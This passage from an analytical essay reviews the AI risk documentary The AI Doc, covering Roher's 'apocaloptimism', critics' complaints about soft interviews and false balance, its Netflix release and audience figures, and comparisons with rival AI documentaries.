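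By the autumn, Roher was talking about his fear more personally. He told Democracy Now! on 8 October that he was "really scared" and struggling to "compartmentalize" what he had learned and what he saw happening around him. The programme's introduction mentions AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release that had further alarmed people who study the subject. A few days later, RadioWest introduced an interview with both directors by saying that what Roher learned had made him feel better "and also worse". Its summary still ends with the idea that the future is up to all of us.

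His emphasis seems to have changed more than his view. In March, he told a story that began in fear and ended with people feeling empowered, but in October he was still afraid, and the fear was affecting his life. That fits a definition that includes anxiety, though it shows how hard the definition is to live by, since compartmentalising separates what Roher's "discipline" requires him to hold together.

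### A forecast, an attitude or a call to act?

Roher gives no probability of catastrophe, and his distrust of confident predictions suggests that he wouldn't want to. As a forecast, apocaloptimism is only the claim that the outcome is open and that people can affect it. MIRI would agree with that claim, since it campaigns for a ban, and so would many accelerationists, since they want people to bring about a good future sooner. On policy, Roher told Winfrey that the film advocates "common sense" measures, but he didn't name any. The film's call for a treaty is more specific than anything he said to her.

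Apocaloptimism is therefore best understood as an attitude combined with a call to act. There is a good practical case for it, because if everyone decides they are powerless, nobody will press the companies to change, whether the risk of disaster is large or small. But people need at least a rough idea of the risk to decide what to ask for. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand might settle for labels and legal liability, while someone who thinks it is one in two would probably want development to stop.

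Mowshowitz, who admires the film, takes its title literally. In his view, it shows how Roher became an apocaloptimist and why he wanted to be one, "as opposed to an argument for apocaloptimism being accurate". He sees a larger message that many people choose to believe false things about AI so they can feel everything will be okay. Roher's language lends this some support, because he talks about "choosing" and "refusing to be cynical". But people can also have reasons for a belief they want to be true, and Roher offers some, even if Sora is a weak one. Mowshowitz agrees that the future is unwritten and that humanity can choose a different path, but he objects to people taking comfort in false beliefs.

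He was partly answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who reviewed the film in *The AI Doc* (2026), a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen found the film better and smarter than he had expected, but thought its last section was easy to mock. That section expresses hope for a civil-rights-style movement on AI, negotiations with China and a strong voice for trade unions. Cowen calls this "the people's romance", borrowing a phrase from the economist Dan Klein, and says that in reality the national security establishment will continue to make the final decisions. He thinks a "Straussian" reading of the film, one that looks for a hidden message, supports his view, though the film-makers probably didn't intend it.

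Mowshowitz replies that Cowen is assuming a lot. The objection works only if security officials already make these decisions or soon will, and if the public can't influence them or they can't take part in international cooperation. His answer to Cowen is "not with that attitude". Cowen offers no evidence in the post, and in a democracy security officials answer to elected politicians. Some people close to the security establishment also want those politicians to do more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington national security think tank, features on its website The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026), which recommends the film and argues that Congress "cannot afford to stay passive". The article doesn't show that anyone in power has changed course, but it suggests that the film can reach the people Cowen has in mind.

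Cowen's objection is more damaging to Roher's advice about everyday life. If enough plumbers refuse to use a bad AI tool, the company may change what it sells. It is much less clear how such choices would influence officials negotiating with China over the most capable systems. People would need organisations that those officials can't ignore, and Roher doesn't tell Winfrey's audience which ones to join or build.

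## How critics and audiences received the film

Most critics recommended the film, though more mildly than its 86 per cent score on Rotten Tomatoes suggests. That score is the share of reviews the site classed as positive, out of 57 counted by October 2026. The critics' average rating was 7.4 out of 10. Metacritic, which averages critics' marks, gave the film 65 out of 100 in April, based on only ten reviews.

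Admirers mostly praise the film's purpose and look. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, most likes that it tries to start a conversation more than to reach conclusions. Fox News calls Roher "a perfect vessel" for the public's exhaustion and anxiety about AI, and commends art director Benjamin Fieschi-Rose for the stop-motion animation. Common Sense Media, which reviews films for parents, likes the handmade art because it draws attention to people rather than machines, which is much the same reason Tyrell wanted it.

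Several reviewers thought the film was for beginners. Engadget found little new in it and recommended Hao's book instead, while Screen Daily expected it to appeal mostly to people who hadn't been following the subject. Many of the disagreements below are ultimately about whether an introductory film also has to investigate its guests' claims.

### Did Roher go too easy on his guests?

Critics most often complain that Roher doesn't challenge the people he interviews. Screen Daily calls the film "toothless" and contrasts it with *Navalny*, in which Roher sometimes asked his subject tough questions. TheWrap objects that the film barely engages with the "gigantic conflict of interest" of Altman and the other executives, who profit if people adopt AI quickly. Variety reported that the film impressed the public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Muldowney and Bender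 take as a sign that it lacks credibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that Roher didn't grill the executives and thinks he was right not to. Roher doesn't know enough about the technology to ask the hardest questions, so in Mowshowitz's view he did better to keep his guests talking earnestly. The method had some success. Altman told him it was "impossible" to promise that everything would be fine, which is a striking thing for the head of an AI company to say to an expectant father, and a hostile interviewer might have got a prepared answer instead.

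But this defence covers only Roher, who had a large team, so the missing follow-up questions are harder to justify than the friendly tone. Tremper, who had confidential sources at the labs, could have suggested some. Some would have needed no technical knowledge, since anyone who hears Altman say that OpenAI has protocols for a model that goes rogue can ask what they are and who decides to use them. The editors could also have added a challenge afterwards, in Roher's voice-over or from another interviewee, without spoiling the mood in the room.

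The film also does little to challenge guests who aren't executives. Muldowney and Bender, who was herself an interviewee, object to one speaker's claim that AI can make images and video "from scratch", because developers build these systems from enormous collections of existing pictures and footage. Another speaker reasons that because a language model learns patterns such as where full stops go, AI can uncover the patterns of "the entire universe and everything in it". AI has found useful patterns well beyond language, such as in the shapes of proteins, but success in some fields doesn't show that it will succeed in all of them, and viewers new to the subject are the least able to notice this flaw in the argument.

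Roher also seems to agree with whoever spoke last. Mowshowitz calls this "a feature, not a bug", because Roher is open about it and viewers can watch him being swayed. Screen Daily didn't believe his relief when the optimists cheered him up. Muldowney and Bender noticed that many clips in the film's third group of interviews come from conversations the audience has already seen. Roher therefore can't have met these people in quite the order the story implies, which counts against Mowshowitz's charitable reading.

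### The father at the centre

Reviewers disagreed about Roher's presence on screen. Fox News considers him a good stand-in for a worried public. TheWrap finds the film self-centred because it keeps returning to his face and fears, even though AI affects nearly everyone in the audience.

In the summer of 2026, Documentary magazine columnists anlen and Cizek (2026) made fun of AI documentaries driven by the "existential musing of a first-time dad", complete with footage of dad and baby. Their column, *9 Red Flags to Look For in AI Documentaries in 2026*, also warns about films featuring a former technology insider "who now regrets everything". They name no film and say they have seen every item on their list more than once, but both descriptions come close to *The AI Doc*, which features Harris, a former Google employee.

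Roher's question about having a child is a familiar device, but it holds together a film with dozens of speakers. Its less obvious drawback is that it invites the executives to answer as parents. When Roher asks Altman whether he is scared, Altman can reply, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." The answer is disarming, but it reveals nothing about OpenAI. The device also leaves little room for questions about how a society would work. TheWrap points out that the optimists promise a world in which nobody needs a job without explaining who would pay for anything. Health insurers, for instance, will still want premiums from people who have lost their jobs to AI.

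TheWrap and Screen Daily were surprised that the film barely addresses AI's threat to artists and film-makers, a subject Roher discussed at length in his interview with POV.

### Two charges of false balance

In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of false balance, which means presenting opposed views as equally supported when the evidence favours one of them. She argues that it gives people who predict extinction an authority they haven't earned. Her example is that Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, appears alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction.

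He did write it, but the comparison is unfair. Yudkowsky has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, and some highly qualified people share his concern, though they are less certain. In May 2023, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A film about AI that left this view out, or treated it as a fringe belief, would misrepresent the field.

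Weiss-Blatt is more persuasive about what the film doesn't tell viewers about its guests. The film places Harris between the pessimists and the accelerationists, and gradually adopts his account. Harris's Center for Humane Technology, which helped start the project, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The grant was partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. This doesn't make Harris wrong or insincere, but the film should have disclosed, if only in a caption, that he runs a campaign, because viewers may take him for a neutral guide.

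Weiss-Blatt also thinks the film should have included its guests' more extreme statements, and that it is "sanding off" such opinions to make the speakers acceptable to a mainstream audience. Leahy has said elsewhere that he isn't sure humanity will "get out of this decade". Ladish once called for the government to stop Meta from releasing its Llama 2 model, though he later changed his position. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

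That is only half right about Yudkowsky. He predicts "abrupt extermination" on screen, but the film leaves out his remedy. He was writing about how to enforce an international agreement when he proposed it, which Weiss-Blatt doesn't mention. That context makes the omission more important, because the film ends by asking viewers to press for a treaty, and they could reasonably want to know how far some supporters of a treaty would go to enforce it.

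Weiss-Blatt's example about Harris is weaker. Harris looks moved when Roher talks about his father's cancer treatment and hopes that AI might help. She contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which Harris said he wouldn't have accepted an AI cure for his own mother's cancer if the world went extinct a year later. Almost nobody would accept that trade. Harris's doubtful assumption is that the cure and the catastrophe come together, but his remark is a more dramatic version of his argument in the film that benefits and harms aren't symmetrical.

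Critics who focus on AI's present harms accuse the film of a different imbalance. Muldowney and Bender argue that the pessimists and optimists both exaggerate what AI can do, so a film that alternates between them gives the audience hype from both sides. Gebru apparently regrets taking part, and has complained online that the film-makers sprinkled in a few sceptics like chocolate chips.

Mowshowitz observes that people who call the film one-sided disagree about which side it favours, but that doesn't prove the film is balanced. Weiss-Blatt thinks little of Hao's warning about water, so she isn't asking for more of what Bender and Gebru wanted. But she agrees with Bender that the film spends a great deal of time on sweeping forecasts and does almost nothing to check them. Better fact-checking would partly answer both critics, while longer interviews with Gebru would answer only Bender.

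### Praise from opposite camps

The film also won approval from people who disagree about AI. Mowshowitz reports that the accelerationist Verdon called it good and "pretty balanced in the end", and that Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, an institute that wants to ban frontier AI development, highly recommended it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries about extinction, said it would be good if everyone watched it.

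These reactions are decent evidence that Roher and Tyrell represented each camp in terms its members accept. They also suggest that Kwan kept his promise to the interviewees that the film would be even-handed.

It is much weaker evidence that the film gives an accurate picture of AI, because each camp may think that its own side won. Mowshowitz believes the optimists' section shows outsiders that there are no good arguments for having nothing to worry about. He reports that the writer Aella left the cinema angry with the optimists for not making any good arguments. Verdon, one of the optimists, presumably thinks more highly of his own performance.

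The film largely takes for granted that AI will soon be powerful enough to transform the world. Verdon and MIRI both believe this too, though they disagree about whether the transformation will be wonderful or fatal. Their shared approval of the film doesn't show whether the belief is true, and the people most likely to question it, such as Bender, disliked the film. The belief has become easier to defend as AI has improved, but the film should still have let someone argue against it properly.

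### Cinemas, Peacock and Netflix

The film took about $1.3 million at the box office, which is only a little over 100,000 admissions at typical American ticket prices. When to Stream's *THE AI DOC Gets Peacock Streaming Premiere Date* (2026) reports that the film was available to buy or rent at home from 14 April, less than three weeks after it opened, and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May. One viewer wrote on Rotten Tomatoes in April that everyone should have to watch it, but people who post reviews of a documentary are rarely typical of its audience.

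Supporters have tried to bring the film to a wider audience outside cinemas. The education writer fitzyhistory wants schools to make it required viewing, and the Center for Humane Technology asks its followers to share it with five people and host a screening. In a comment on that appeal, Sister Rose Pacatte said she had heard Harris and others discuss AI and the film in May at a Vatican-sponsored event at the Pontifical Urban University in Rome.

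The film's best chance of a mass audience came when Netflix added it on 15 September 2026. The nonprofit announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure describes availability rather than viewing, and even so it may be too high. The Netflix deal covered the United States, and Netflix's page for the film lists it as unavailable in at least one other country. A reader in Australia complained beneath the announcement that the YouTube link didn't work there either.

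The film didn't reach Netflix's worldwide top ten for English-language films in either of its first two weeks. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) shows *Shrek* in tenth place for 14–20 September with 2.2 million views, which Netflix calculates by dividing the hours watched by the running time. The next week, according to The Futon Critic, *Top Gun: Maverick* came tenth with 2.5 million.

These charts are a poor test of the film's popularity because Netflix offered it mainly to Americans, and it was competing with titles available almost everywhere. They do show that *The AI Doc* had no more than about 2.2 million views in its first six days on the service, so it wasn't a global hit. Even with far fewer views than that, it could have reached several times as many people in a week as it had in cinemas.

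### Was the Netflix date arranged?

Days before the film's release, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety covered his departure in its September newsletter. Some people online found the timing suspicious. The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) reports that they called the film "propaganda", and itself raises the possibility of a "narrative op", in which wealthy institutions steer public debate. The article mentions money from the Open Society and Ford foundations but doesn't connect it to the release date.

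The studios' usual streaming schedule is a much better explanation for the September Netflix date. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc' Sets September Netflix Release*, explains that films from Universal and Focus Features typically spend four months on Peacock before moving to Netflix for ten. *The AI Doc* arrived on Peacock on 15 May, and four months later is 15 September. Moore's article was already online by 18 August, and What's on Netflix's *Every New Documentary Coming to Netflix in September 2026* (2026) also gave the 15 September date in August.

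Netflix therefore can't have chosen the date in response to the resignation. Coxon could in theory have timed his departure to suit the film, but nobody has produced evidence that he did. Campaigners took advantage of the coincidence. The Center for Humane Technology published its appeal on the day of the release and urged readers to "create a moment that permanently changes AI's trajectory".

### What influence would look like

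Harris told the Associated Press he hoped the film would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth' or 'The Social Dilemma' for AI". *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, took about $24 million in American cinemas, far more than *The AI Doc*. A film with a small audience can still be influential if the right people see it.

A general rise in public concern about AI wouldn't show that the film had the effect Harris wanted. In September alone, people were also hearing about the Anthropic resignation and an essay in which Dario Amodei called for slower development. Many also had other reasons to worry, such as their jobs. Greater worry among people who have seen the film than among those who haven't wouldn't show it either, because worried people are more likely to choose a documentary about AI.

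Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning people to watch either the film or something else, then asking both groups about AI several months later. The economist Grant Jacobsen made a cruder comparison for *An Inconvenient Truth* in a 2011 paper on voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments meant to cancel out a person's emissions. In the two months after that film's release, offset purchases rose by about 50 per cent in areas near a cinema showing it, relative to areas farther away. He found little sign that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

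That result should temper hopes for *The AI Doc*, because an emotional film can make people act once without making them campaigners. The Center for Humane Technology wants "massive public pressure" that changes law and companies' incentives, so the most useful evidence would be what viewers do after seeing the film. The film's QR code and the "Human Movement" should make it possible to count how many viewers signed up and how many were still active six months later. Stronger evidence would be a legislator who changed a vote or drafted a bill and cited constituents who had seen the film.

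### Other films, other problems

*The AI Doc* was one of several AI documentaries to appear at about the same time, and they differ on what the problem is. *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York, concentrates on the danger. Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* describes that film as "designed to instill deep-set fear of AI" and says it succeeds. Roher begins with the same fear but spends much of his film looking for a way to live with it.

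*Deepfaking Sam Altman*, by Adam Bhala Lough, is about imitation and consent. Altman wouldn't return his calls, so Lough built an AI copy called Sam Bot, which Fortune says captures Altman's calm, almost soothing way of speaking. When lawyers warned him about using it, Lough replied that Altman had already done the same to the actor Scarlett Johansson. Johansson had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, and OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied copying her. Lough's reply is a doubtful legal defence, since a wrong done to Johansson wouldn't give him any rights over Altman, but copying Altman is an effective demonstration because it puts the head of an AI company in the position of people whose likenesses AI has borrowed. Roher interviewed Altman himself for about an hour and could have asked him about this.

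Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* is the film's closest rival and its sharpest contrast. It premiered at the same Sundance festival and also features Bender. Both films grew out of their directors' reactions to generative AI. Roher was terrified and impressed by an image generator. Veatch, whom OpenAI had invited to test Sora with other artists, was horrified by its racist and sexist output and then by the company's lack of interest in the problem. She then interviewed about three dozen experts and traced the statistics behind machine learning back to the eugenics movement, which held that societies should control who has children. Inverse notes that she relies on philosophers, cultural critics and historians, while Roher relies on technologists.

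Veatch told Computer Weekly, "This is not about technology, it's about power." She considers boosters and doomers "two sides of the same coin" because both fixate on superintelligence, which distracts people from who owns AI and whom it harms. Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* (2026) observes that her film and Roher's both end in calls to action but reach them differently. A treaty to slow the AI race makes sense if the race is the problem, but it would do little about who holds power, because the same companies would still be developing AI.

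Veatch's history fills a gap in *The AI Doc*, but it doesn't prove as much as she wants it to. One of her most potent conclusions, according to the Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, is that "artificial intelligence" is only a marketing phrase, coined in the 1950s to attract funding. Even if researchers chose the name to please their backers, that doesn't settle what today's systems can do. Someone can think both that the companies have too much power and that what they are building is dangerous.

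The director of *Ghost in the Machine* gets infuriated when people compare her film with *The AI Doc*. She told The Nerve that the difference is between "being in the pocket of Big Tech and being an independent voice". That is unfair to Roher, because his guests had no control over his message and he has called Altman the scariest of them. He did need the companies' cooperation, though, and she didn't. ITVS's page for *Ghost in the Machine* gives its premiere date as 14 September 2026, the day before *The AI Doc* arrived on Netflix, so American viewers could soon compare the two.
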